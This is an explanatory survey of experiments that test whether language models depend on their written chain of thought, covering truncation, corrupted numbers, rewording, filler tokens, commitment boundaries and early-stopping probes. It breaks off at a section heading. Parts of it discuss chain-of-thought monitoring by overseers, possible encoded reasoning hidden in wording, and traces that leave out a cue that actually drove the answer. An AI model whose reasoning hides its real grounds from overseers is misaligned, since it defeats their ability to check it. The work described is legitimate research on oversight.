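# Testing whether language models use their written reasoning by cutting, corrupting, rewording or replacing it

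## What the experiments test and how they are set up

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, running a round of computation over all the text so far to choose each token. It can answer a question straight away or write out some working first. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, called this working a chain of thought (CoT), meaning a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that lead to the final output. They put eight worked examples before each question. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The solution states that the cans hold 6 balls, adds 5 and 6, and then gives the answer, 11. With these examples in the prompt, very large models wrote steps of their own, and the largest ones more than doubled their accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school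 maths word problems.

A trace is the full text of one chain of thought. In 2022 a trace was typically a few sentences that a prompt elicited from the model. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which need no examples in the prompt and can write traces of thousands of tokens before they answer. Developers usually train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its final answer is right, or distillation, which trains a model to imitate the output of an existing reasoning model.

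*State over Tokens* (2025) treats the tokens of a reasoning trace as carriers of state. Each round of computation starts afresh from the text, so the text passes intermediate results from one round to the next. It could do this even if the model uses the text differently from how a reader would understand it. The paper therefore rejects the inference that a trace describes how the model reached its answer because it reads like an explanation and improves the answer.

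The difference matters to anyone who reads traces to check on a model. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when systems think in human language, overseers can look for an intent to misbehave, though they will miss some misbehaviour. More ordinary uses also depend on the model using its written reasoning to reach its answer. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) describe a doctor who corrects one item on a model's diagnostic checklist and expects the diagnosis to change accordingly. If the model took its diagnosis directly from the patient's notes, the correction will not change it.

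### Dependence and faithfulness

The property overseers want from a trace is usually called faithfulness. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020): a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge will believe it. People can't judge faithfulness by reading the explanation closely either, since, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to do so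 would not need the explanation.

Experiments on the trace measure dependence, which is how much the answer changes when somebody changes the trace. Dependence is narrower than faithfulness, and either can occur without the other. A model may rely heavily on a trace that omits part of the real reason for its answer. It may also work out an answer before writing anything and then accurately describe how it did so, in which case altering the description would not change the answer. Lanham and colleagues allow for this second case, claiming only that when reasoning does not affect the answer, there is no strong reason to expect it to be faithful. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, are stricter and treat passing such tests as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues' position seems easier to defend,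 and it implies that a low dependence score weakens the case for trusting a trace without refuting it.

Whether written reasoning is useful to an overseer is a separate question from whether the model uses it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-14B look for security flaws in computer code and had a jury of three language models grade its analyses. The jury saw the code, the reasoning trace, DeepSeek-14B's answer and a reference answer. It gave the right grade 42% of the time, while always giving the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time. Yet when Li and colleagues altered an internal signal linked to one of the stated reasoning steps, some of DeepSeek-14B's verdicts changed, which is at least some evidence that the step played a part.

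### Two routes from question to answer

A question can affect a model's answer by two routes. The model can use the question to write a reasoning trace and then draw the answer from the trace, or it can draw the answer directly from the question, which is still in its context, without using the trace. Both routes can operate at once. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) writes them as P → C → A and P → A, where P is the prompt, C is the chain of thought and A is the answer.

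A transcript cannot separate the two routes, because a trace that argues for an answer and then gives it fits either one. Better accuracy does not separate them either. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) lists three possible sources of the gain: the visible words, the extra computation, or hidden states that the words help to organise. To measure how far agreement can mislead, Somov and colleagues had twelve models fill in a structured intermediate step, such as a list of answers to sub-questions, from which a fixed rule gives the correct decision. On the AVeriTeC fact-checking dataset, the models' verdicts matched their own intermediate answers about 72% of the time. When the researchers edited those answers, only about 49% of verdicts matched them both before and after the edit.

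An intervention separates the routes: the experimenter holds the question fixed, changes only the trace, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the trace has the property that Jia and colleagues call necessity. They also require a faithful trace to be sufficient and complete. A trace is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer (H(A | C) is low), and complete if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the trace is given (I(P; A | C) ≈ 0). If a model follows its trace but also uses a tip from the prompt that it never mentions, the trace is necessary but not complete.

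*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) measures both routes with causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. One of its questions is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. A variant replaces Vulcan with Neptune, and each version has its own trace. Keeping the Vulcan question but supplying the Neptune trace gives the indirect effect, which is the loss of accuracy that occurs through the trace. Changing the question but keeping the Vulcan trace gives the direct effect. For OpenAI's GPT-4, the indirect effect was 40 points and the direct effect 22 on StrategyQA, the set of yes-or-no questions that includes this example. On a set of questions about causes, the indirect effect was 29 points and the direct effect 48, so the same model can rely mainly on its trace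 for one kind of task and mainly on the question itself for another.

These experiments change the trace and leave the question alone. In a separate line of research, which includes 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, researchers plant a hint in the question and check whether the trace mentions it.

### Forerunners

Wei and colleagues had already tested which part of the written reasoning improves accuracy. In one variation, the model wrote only an equation before its answer, which helped on problems of one or two steps but not much on GSM8K. In another, it wrote only dots, as many as the equation had characters. In a third, it gave its reasoning after the answer. Accuracy with the dots or the late reasoning was about the same as with no chain of thought, which is evidence against explaining the gain by extra computation alone or by the model just recalling relevant knowledge.

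Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, edited the worked examples in the prompt. When they replaced the numbers in the examples with Greek letters, Google's PaLM-62B still solved 25.7% of GSM8K problems, against 27.4% with the examples intact and 10.1% with no reasoning. This shows what a model picks up from a prompt, but gives little evidence about whether the model uses the reasoning it writes itself.

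In *shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, Gao (2023) altered the model's own traces on GSM8K problems that GPT-4 had solved. Gao changed one number in the trace by up to 3, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In 68% of cases the error did not reach the final answer. Gao also wanted to know which earlier numbers each later number depended on. Changing one number at a time can mislead here, because if a figure appears in three places and the model goes with the majority, altering any one of them hardly matters. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among joint contributors, would give each of the three places a third of the credit.

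### The setup of Lanham and colleagues

Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic, ran several such interventions side by side. Their main model was an assistant with 175 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), fine-tuned on human feedback. It was not a reasoning model in the current sense of the term.

They chose eight multiple-choice tasks on which they expected reasoning to help:

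- AQuA: algebra word problems
- LogiQA: logic questions from China's civil service examination
- ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA: school science
- MMLU: mostly exam questions, across 57 subjects
- TruthfulQA: questions that invite common misconceptions
- HellaSwag: choosing the right continuation of a text

Writing a trace raised accuracy on seven of these tasks, but by very different amounts. Accuracy rose from 28% to 43% on AQuA, but by less than a point on ARC Easy, where the model already scored 96% without a trace. On HellaSwag, accuracy fell.

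For each question, the researchers sampled 100 traces, with enough randomness that they differed, and split each trace into sentences, counting each sentence as a step. Traces had a mean of four steps, and 89% had between three and six. A separate prompt then told the model to give the single most likely answer given everything above, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each option. Because the answer is prompted separately, researchers can easily replace the trace with any other text, even one that breaks off halfway. An answer obtained by stopping the trace at a chosen point is called a forced answer, or the no-CoT answer if there is no written reasoning at all.

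In one example from AQuA, 30% of Huhulians, an imaginary people, own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model must find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. The options are 0.084%, 24%, 4.67%, 7.2% and 15.6%. The model's trace has four sentences: the first restates the 30%, the second restates the 24%, the third multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 0.072, or 7.2%, and the fourth names choice D. The model then answers D on the separate prompt.

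### Three hypotheses and their tests

That trace is correct and easy to follow, but it could still misrepresent how the model arrived at D as its answer. Lanham and colleagues considered three ways this might happen.

The reasoning might be post-hoc, meaning that the model settled on D before writing the trace and the working didn't change its answer. Two interventions test this. The first cuts the trace short, for instance after the sentence about the 24%, and forces the model to answer. If it already answers D, the multiplication that follows changed nothing. The second inserts a mistake, such as changing 24% to 20%, and lets the model write the rest of the trace. If the model follows its own text, it should arrive at 6%, but if it had already settled on D, it should still pick D. In both tests, how much the answer depended on the trace varied widely from task to task.

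A second possibility is that the model uses the trace for computation it doesn't write down. Each token gives it another round of computation before it has to answer, so the sentences about televisions might be little more than padding. To test this, the researchers replaced the whole trace with filler tokens, each made up of a space and three full stops. The number of filler tokens ranged from zero to the length of the longest trace sampled for that question. If the filler alone had raised accuracy, the model would have been doing useful computation that its words did not show, but the filler did not improve this model's accuracy.

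The third possibility is encoded reasoning, in which details such as the choice of a synonym or the placing of a comma might carry information that a human reader would not find in the meaning of the words. Lanham and colleagues thought training on human feedback could produce this, for example if it rewarded right answers while discouraging long ones. In their test, a language model rewords the opening sentences, and the original model then finishes the trace. The rewording model is not given the question, so it has no incentive to add reasoning that would help answer it. It also leaves the end of the trace unchanged, because the last sentence nearly always states the answer and would still state it after rewording. If the original wording held a hidden code, rewording should remove it and lower accuracy, but accuracy hardly changed.

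Lanham and colleagues called their approach "defense-in-depth", with each test meant to rule out one class of failure. They did not present any of the results as proof that a trace is faithful. If cutting the television trace short changes the answer, the model had not settled on D beforehand, but the phrasing of the missing sentences, rather than the arithmetic in them, may still have led it there. Rewording addresses only that possibility. The researchers had no independent view of the model's real reasoning to check a trace against, and they accepted that their list of hypotheses might be incomplete. They mention but set aside a fourth hypothesis, that a careful style might prompt the model to imitate a careful writer and so improve its answers whatever the steps contain.

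Jacovi and Goldberg had noticed the same asymmetry in tests of explanations generally. One counterexample can show that an explanation method is not always faithful, but proving that it is would require checking an enormous number of inputs. They thought strict faithfulness would probably never be found, and asked researchers to measure instead how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or kind of input.

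## Cutting short chains of thought before the answer

In the early answering test, Lanham and colleagues shortened each trace to every possible number of opening sentences, from none to the full text. For each version, the model had to answer from the question and the remaining sentences, without writing further reasoning.

They then checked whether each forced answer matched the one the model gave after the full trace, even if that answer was wrong. The four-sentence television trace yields five forced answers. If the model answers D only once it has the third sentence, which contains the multiplication, that step made a difference. If it answers D with no sentences, none of the four changed its answer.

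### Computing the area over the curve

Researchers can plot how often the forced answer matches the full-trace answer, over many traces, against the share of the trace the model was given. The curve always ends at 100%, because the last point compares the full-trace answer with itself. If the curve is high from the start, the model could usually give the same answer without the trace. If it starts low and climbs late, the answer depended on most of the text.

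The area over the curve (AOC) reduces this to one number, the area between the curve and the 100% line when both axes run from 0 to 1. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a set of four-sentence traces has match rates of 40, 45, 60, 80 and 100% after zero, one, two, three and four sentences. Each sentence is a quarter of the trace. The trapezoid rule averages the match rates at the two ends of each quarter, adds up the four averages and multiplies by the width of a quarter:

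0.25 × (0.425 + 0.525 + 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 0.64

The area under the curve is about 0.64, so the AOC is about 0.36. Real traces differ in length, so Lanham and colleagues calculated an AOC for each length and averaged them, weighting each length by its share of the traces. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead calculated an area for each question and averaged over questions.

Even a model that depended completely on its trace would not score 1, because some early answers match by luck. If a model guessed at random among five options until it had the whole of a four-sentence trace, its AOC would be 0.70. With yes-or-no questions it would be 0.44, so scores on tasks with different numbers of options are not strictly comparable. Wang and colleagues blocked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from using the question directly while it produced its answer, leaving it the trace and the answer options. Its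 AOC on ARC Easy rose from 0.03 to 0.27, which suggests that a score of around 0.3 can reflect heavy dependence.

AOC also doesn't show where in the trace the answers changed. The curve's starting point shows how often the answer without CoT matches the answer after the full trace. In the invented example, reasoning changed 60% of the answers. Lanham and colleagues later used this comparison alone to compare models of different sizes.

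### Results by task

The table gives the early-answering results of Lanham and colleagues for their 175-billion-parameter model, with its accuracy on each task.

| Task | Early-answering AOC | Accuracy without a trace (%) | Accuracy with a trace (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 28 | 43 | +15.3 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 42 | 43 | +1.0 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 68 | 71 | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 71 | 66 | −4.7 |
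| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 59 | 63 | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 82 | 84 | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 88 | 90 | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 96 | 96 | +0.8 |

On AQuA, reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, and answers forced before the last two steps seldom matched the final one. On OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets, reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. With the same prompting, the model therefore depended heavily on its written reasoning for algebra but hardly at all for school science.

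Much smaller and more recent models show the same pattern. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.03 on ARC Easy, 0.09 on ARC Challenge and 0.30 on LogiQA. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30.

When a model has to produce a number rather than pick an option, it can rarely give the right answer early. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B had to stop reasoning and answer after each step on 200 GSM8K problems, and was scored on accuracy rather than agreement with its final answer. It got 1.5% right from the question alone, 14% after two steps, 27% after three and 56% with the full trace.

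The form of the reasoning also affects the result. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used the same test to compare ordinary traces with reasoning split into sub-questions. Ordinary traces scored 10.8 out of 100, sub-questions answered within a single text scored 11.7, and sub-questions answered in separate contexts scored 20.5.

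Lanham and colleagues suggest that dependence varies so much between tasks because the model may rely more on its trace when it can't do the task well without one. Their results fit this closely. AOC falls as accuracy without a trace rises, with only TruthfulQA out of order, and the correlation between the two columns is about −0.94. However, eight tasks and one model are a small sample, and AQuA and LogiQA also both call for explicit logical steps.

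Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, tested a similar idea, that models rely more on their reasoning when they cannot recall the answer. They gave four open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the same MMLU questions in eight languages. They expected models to rely more on their reasoning in languages such as Yoruba, which have little training text. On questions that mainly require knowledge, they found this when they corrupted the trace, reworded it or replaced it with dots. But when they kept only the first third of the trace, the trend was not statistically significant, and on maths and logic questions it reversed. Trace length did not explain the discrepancy. Early answering therefore supports this explanation less strongly than the other interventions do.

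### Dependence and accuracy gain

The model did not always depend more on its trace in tasks where the trace helped more. AQuA had the highest AOC and by far the largest accuracy gain. LogiQA had the second-highest AOC, but reasoning raised accuracy by only one point. On HellaSwag, reasoning lowered accuracy by almost five points, yet the AOC was higher than on four tasks where accuracy rose.

Lanham and colleagues were surprised that AOC showed so little relation to the accuracy gain. The correlation across all eight tasks is about 0.7, but it falls to about −0.1 without AQuA.

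The two measures differ because AOC counts every change of answer, while the accuracy gain is the number of wrong answers that reasoning corrects minus the number of correct answers it makes wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reasoning changes the answer on 30 questions out of 100. It corrects 12 answers, makes 11 wrong, and replaces one wrong answer with another on 7. Accuracy rises by only one point, even though the model depended on its trace for nearly a third of the questions. LogiQA's figures are consistent with this pattern.

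In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) name the two directions of change. In a rescue, the correct answer is not the model's leading answer at the start of the trace but is by the end. In an escape, it leads at the start but no longer does by the end. At each point, they let the model continue many times and record how often it reaches each answer. This shows which answers the reasoning is likely to lead to, whereas forcing an answer would show what the model would say if stopped there. Across sixteen open models and four sets of maths and science questions, models with similar accuracy often differed markedly in how they reached their right and wrong answers.

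In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models, which are ordinary assistants not specially trained to reason at length. They used nine question sets, mostly covering common sense, law-school admission tests or graduate-level science. Reasoning changed the models' answers in 25% of cases, but accuracy rose by only about half a percentage point on average across the 27 pairings of model and question set. Individual results ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 11.

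A small accuracy gain is therefore poor evidence that a model ignored its reasoning. Dependence on the reasoning can matter to someone overseeing the model even when it lowers accuracy, because reading a trace that led the model into a mistake may help them find the mistake.

### What an unchanged answer implies

Lanham and colleagues treat an answer that has stopped changing as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. This inference is reasonable but can be wrong.

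A model forced to answer early may reach its answer in a different way from the one it uses when it continues reasoning. With no trace, it might pick D on the television question because 7.2% looks about right for a quarter of 30%. Given room to write, it might do the multiplication and pick D from the result. Cutting the trace would leave the answer at D, although the multiplication produced it in the full run. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) likewise notes that early answering tests whether the model needed the reasoning, not whether the reasoning influenced the answer. The paper adds that asking for only the answer may itself change how the model processes the question. Evidence from inside the model could help, and *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) looks for internal evidence of what it calls pre-committed answers, which the model settles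 on before it writes anything.

The model might also consider other options and then return to its first choice, so that the forced answers at the start and end match. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore tracked the probability the model gave to its final answer after each step. In the instruction-tuned models, this probability stayed nearly flat on most tasks, which supports the view that the reasoning is post-hoc. It moved considerably more on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Flat probabilities are better evidence of post-hoc reasoning than matching answers alone, but they cannot rule out that the model would have reached the same answer with or without the reasoning.

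Changed answers should also be interpreted with care, because cutting a trace can leave a text unlike anything the model saw in training. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) suggests this as one reason early answering gave inconsistent results across models. None of the faithfulness metrics it compared beat the baseline on every model and task. Lanham and colleagues cut between sentences, but Resck and colleagues cut after a fixed share of the tokens, which can leave a sentence unfinished.

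Another worry is that the model copies its answer from the last sentence, which usually states it. If so, accuracy should hold steady until the cut removes that sentence, then drop and stay low. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) instead reports that accuracy fell smoothly, almost in a straight line, as more of the end of the reasoning was cut. Deleting only the sentences that announce an answer made little or no difference. In that experiment, at least, the earlier sentences were useful too.

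Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful. They still consider the test informative, because reasoning that affects the answer has fewer ways of being unfaithful.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a cue to the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and looked at cases where the model switched to that option. A small model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 often wrote traces that never mentioned the cue, yet its confidence in the suggested option rose as the trace went on. The trace influenced the answer but left out a main reason for it. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, confidence in the suggested option was high throughout, even when the trace acknowledged the cue. Early answering would therefore score the distilled model's traces as more faithful, although they often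 left out the cue.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also found that a model's dependence on its reasoning and the faithfulness of that reasoning do not reliably go together. Answers mostly stayed the same after reasoning when the model already strongly favoured one option, while unfaithful reasoning was more common when its initial preference was weak. If that holds more widely, the questions where early answering shows the least dependence on reasoning are not necessarily those with the least faithful reasoning.

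## Cutting the long traces of reasoning models

Lanham and colleagues' traces were about four sentences long. A reasoning model may write hundreds of sentences on one question, trying an approach, dropping it, reaching an answer and then checking that answer several times. Researchers can cut such a trace at many points to see when the final answer first appears and how often the answer changes before then. Getting the model to answer after a cut also takes more work than it does with short traces.

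### Forcing an answer in the middle of a trace

A reasoning model writes its trace inside a thinking block, with one special marker to open the block and another to close it, and gives its answer after the closing marker. If researchers only delete the end of the trace, the model carries on thinking. They therefore insert the closing marker after the last sentence they keep, and add a suffix that starts the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used the suffix "Therefore, the final answer is", followed by the opening of a box, the format in which these models usually give mathematical answers. The model had at most 64 tokens in which to fill the box. In symbols, the model receives

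X_i = P + open + C_i + close + S

where P is the prompt, C_i is the first i sentences of the trace and S is the suffix. X_0 gives the no-CoT answer and X_n gives the answer after the full trace.

Inserting the closing marker does not always stop a model from reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted it into the traces of four reasoning models, using two methods to choose where to cut. Sometimes the model continued reasoning and later wrote a second closing marker. This happened in 16% or 28% of cases, depending on the method, for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and in 34% or 23% for QwQ-32B, but in less than 3% for Qwen3-14B and a smaller distilled model. None of the four did this after closing the block themselves. For the 14-billion-parameter distilled model on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, the rate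 was low when the cut removed less than a fifth of the trace, but about 40% when it removed more than nine-tenths.

When this happens, the forced answer reflects new reasoning as well as the sentences the researchers kept, so an early cut can look harmless when it is not. Koh and colleagues tested this by making the 14-billion-parameter model give more weight to the inserted marker as it wrote its answer. On the 99 MATH-500 questions where the model had resumed reasoning, it now mostly stopped doing so, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 80%. The resumed reasoning had apparently replaced some of what the cut removed.

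No-CoT answers have the same problem. When Koh and colleagues had QwQ-32B skip the thinking block, it still reasoned afterward on 60% of questions and wrote an average of nearly 4,800 tokens after the block. It scored 80% this way and 83% with its normal reasoning, but the small gap doesn't show that it could do without reasoning.

Adding a suffix largely solves the problem. With the 14-billion-parameter model, opening an answer box after the marker reduced the rate from 16% to under 2%, and inserting a phrase before the marker to announce the answer reduced it to 0.1%. The box and 64-token limit that Scalena and colleagues used should therefore have prevented most resumed reasoning. However, a suffix makes the model give an answer even if it has not reached one, and Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that it may push the model to commit when it would otherwise have kept deliberating.

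### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues wanted to find the point in a trace where the model settles on its final answer. They made the model answer after every sentence of the trace, as in Lanham and colleagues' test. They tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B on MATH-500, AIME 2025 (harder competition problems), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and GPQA-Diamond (a selection of GPQA questions).

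They also recorded the step confidence, p_i, which is the probability of the model's most likely first answer token after i sentences. The threshold for a confident answer is halfway between the confidence without reasoning and the confidence after the full trace:

τ = p_0 + ½(p_n − p_0)

A step is a no-guess if the confidence is no higher than τ. If the confidence is above τ, the step is a mid-guess when the forced answer differs from the final answer and a final-guess when they agree. In this example, which uses invented numbers, confidence rises from 0.20 to 0.90 over five sentences, so τ is 0.55.

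| Sentences kept | Forced answer | Step confidence | Change | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.20 | | no-guess |
| 1 | 12 | 0.25 | +0.05 | no-guess |
| 2 | 18 | 0.60 | +0.35 | mid-guess |
| 3 | 18 | 0.35 | −0.25 | no-guess |
| 4 | 24 | 0.88 | +0.53 | final-guess |
| 5 | 24 | 0.90 | +0.02 | final-guess |

The commitment boundary is the step with the largest rise in confidence, here the fourth sentence. Under this definition, the boundary could in principle fall at an intermediate guess that the model later drops. An appendix avoids this problem by describing p_i as the probability of the final answer's first token, which is not quite the same quantity. The problem may matter little in practice, because the text up to the boundary always produced the final answer in the AIME 2025 traces of gpt-oss-20b that the researchers used for a further test.

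Confidence usually rose suddenly. In gpt-oss-20b's traces, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13–23% of the tokens for gemma-4-26B and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b, and its position depended more on the model than on task difficulty. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the threshold in every trace analysed. The paper calls the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

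Scalena and colleagues calculated these percentages after dropping every trace where the model was right without reasoning, and every trace that raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This selection was reasonable, because a boundary means little if the model had the answer from the start. But it means the percentages do not describe the average trace. Including the questions that the model could answer at once would probably have made its reasoning look less necessary.

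Nearly all the traces left after this selection also end with the correct answer, so there are few in which the model settled on a wrong answer and checking it might have helped. The researchers also dropped traces where a different answer began with the same token as the final one, because the first token's probability could not be used to distinguish the two answers. This removed about 9% of traces overall, but 57% of gemma-4-26B's traces on AIME 2025.

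### Corrupting the text on each side

Scalena and colleagues then changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces by up to 5 in either direction. In one condition, they cut the trace at the boundary and corrupted numbers in what remained. In the other, they kept the full trace and corrupted only numbers after the boundary. When they changed 20% of the numbers, 61% of answers stayed the same in the first condition and 95% in the second. When they changed half, 27% and 72% stayed the same.

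The text before the boundary clearly matters more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. In the first condition the model had no later text that might have restated the correct figures, while in the second it still had a clean copy of the reasoning that led to its answer. A fairer test would corrupt the early numbers and keep the rest of the trace.

The second condition also counts against calling the late text epiphenomenal. When half of the numbers in the late text were wrong, 28% of answers changed, even though the text before the boundary was intact and was enough to give the original answer. The model must therefore have used the late text to some extent. It may have followed a corrupted check to a new answer or simply copied a corrupted restatement of the old one, and the test does not distinguish these.

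### Detecting the boundary while the model is writing

Finding the boundary by forcing an answer after every sentence is slow, and it requires a finished trace. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether each sentence was a no-guess, a mid-guess or a final-guess. The probes saw only the current sentence and those before it, so they could run while the model was writing. The researchers trained them on MATH-500 and also tested them on the other three datasets. (Boppana and colleagues compare probes with forced answers in *Reasoning Theater*, also from 2026.)

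In the main test, the researchers stopped the trace once a probe had predicted a final guess for two sentences in a row. This saved up to 55% of the tokens in the median trace. That figure comes partly from gemma-4-26B on MATH-500, where the probe never fired in a quarter of the traces and fired too early in 16%. The best saving for gpt-oss-20b was 35%.

Stopping early also reduced accuracy. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b kept 89% of its full accuracy when the researchers stopped it at the first final-guess prediction, which saved 39% of the tokens. When they waited for five such predictions in a row, it kept 98% and saved 26%. On ZebraLogic, accuracy fell from 97% to 86%, and stopping saved only 6% of the tokens. The probes did better than cutting every trace at the same fixed percentage, so the activations contain information about when the answer settles. But the researchers trained the probes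 on labels from forced answers, so the probes' results are not independent evidence that those labels are right.

### Other measures of when the answer settles

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, looked for the earliest sentence after which the forced answer never changes. They divided that sentence's position by the number of sentences in the trace to get an answer convergence ratio. For a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the ratio was most often close to 0 on the factual questions of NaturalQuestions. It was most often about 0.8 on GSM8K and MATH-500, and about 0.9 on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2024. By this measure, the answer to a typical maths problem settles only in the last fifth of the trace, much later than Scalena and colleagues' boundary.

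Both the models and the measures differ. One brief change of answer near the end is enough to push the convergence ratio close to 1, but it may not change the position of the largest rise in confidence. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced Qwen3 and gpt-oss models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning and found that brief changes are common. On maths problems, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences about three times per trace. They smoothed out these changes by accepting a new answer only once it had held for several sentences in a row.

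The main result is that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. Both figures are averaged across four very different tasks.

| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Answer never changed (%), before / after smoothing | Changes per trace, before / after | Tokens after the last change, if any (%), before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 59 / 67 | 3.6 / 0.6 | 36 / 43 |
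| Maths with numerical answers | 19 / 24 | 7.2 / 1.6 | 43 / 52 |
| Writing a search query | 54 / 63 | 0.9 / 0.4 | 65 / 45 |
| Choosing a software tool | 98 / 99 | 0.2 / 0.02 | 41 / 57 |

The paper's title fits tool choice much better than maths, where the answer changed in about three-quarters of traces even after smoothing. On harder sets, including AIME 2026 and GPQA-Diamond, 32–67% of the tokens still came after the last change of answer. As with short traces, an answer that never changed does not prove that the model decided immediately.

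Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, found the shortest opening part of each trace from which the model gives the correct answer, and counted the rest as redundant. If the model first answers correctly after four of 20 steps, redundancy is 1 − 4/20, or 80%. They tested DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking on GSM8K and MATH-500, using only the 1,880 traces that ended in a correct answer. Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%. In six of the eight pairings of model and dataset, the first step was enough for the model to answer correctly in at least half of the traces.

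In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to find where log x² is defined. Its first step was enough for the correct answer, but it wrote 85 more, deriving the same result again and discussing whether "log" meant the natural logarithm. On a problem about converting between number bases, it needed all 45 steps. Redundancy fell as problems got harder, but was still between 46% and 85% on the hardest level of MATH-500.

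Zhai and colleagues' definition tends to give high redundancy figures. They never asked for an answer with no reasoning steps, so a question the model could answer without reasoning counts as needing only the first step. Scalena and colleagues removed those questions. Zhai and colleagues also stop at the first correct answer, even if the model would have switched to a wrong one a few steps later, whereas Liu and Wang require the answer to stay the same. Much of the difference between 61–93% redundancy and a convergence ratio of 0.8 could come from these choices.

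### A different model reading the same text

If the first step is enough for a model to reach the answer, that step may contain the solution, or the model may be solving the problem by itself. To distinguish these, Zhai and colleagues gave the same opening steps to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, and told it to rely only on the reasoning provided. Measured this way, redundancy was 31–60%, 9–60 points lower than when each model read its own trace. The gap was smallest for the distilled model on MATH-500 and largest for Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

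Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-30B-Thinking is especially good at extracting an answer from text in its own style, but it may simply be better at maths than GPT-4o-mini and need less help from the text. GPT-4o-mini also saw the problem itself, so it could have solved some of the easier ones despite its instructions. Asking both models to answer without any steps from the trace would have shown how much each could do alone. The control shows that the high redundancy figures depend partly on which model reads the text, so they are not a measure of how early the trace contains the solution.

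### Deleting one step at a time

Zhai and colleagues also deleted single steps and forced the model to answer from the remaining ones. The answer became wrong in at most 8.9% of cases for any model and dataset, and in none of the 698 deletions from DeepSeek-R1's GSM8K traces. They conclude that more than 90% of steps are individually unnecessary.

A model that can do without any single step may still not be able to do without all of them at once, because the same figure may appear in several places, as Gao noted when changing single numbers. The end of the trace also usually contains the answer. When Zhai and colleagues kept only the last 5% of QwQ-32B's traces, the answer was always correct. A step the model needed to find the answer may therefore look unnecessary once the answer appears later in the trace. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that they measure whether the model still needs a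 step, not whether the step was useless when the model wrote it.

### The cost of stopping too soon

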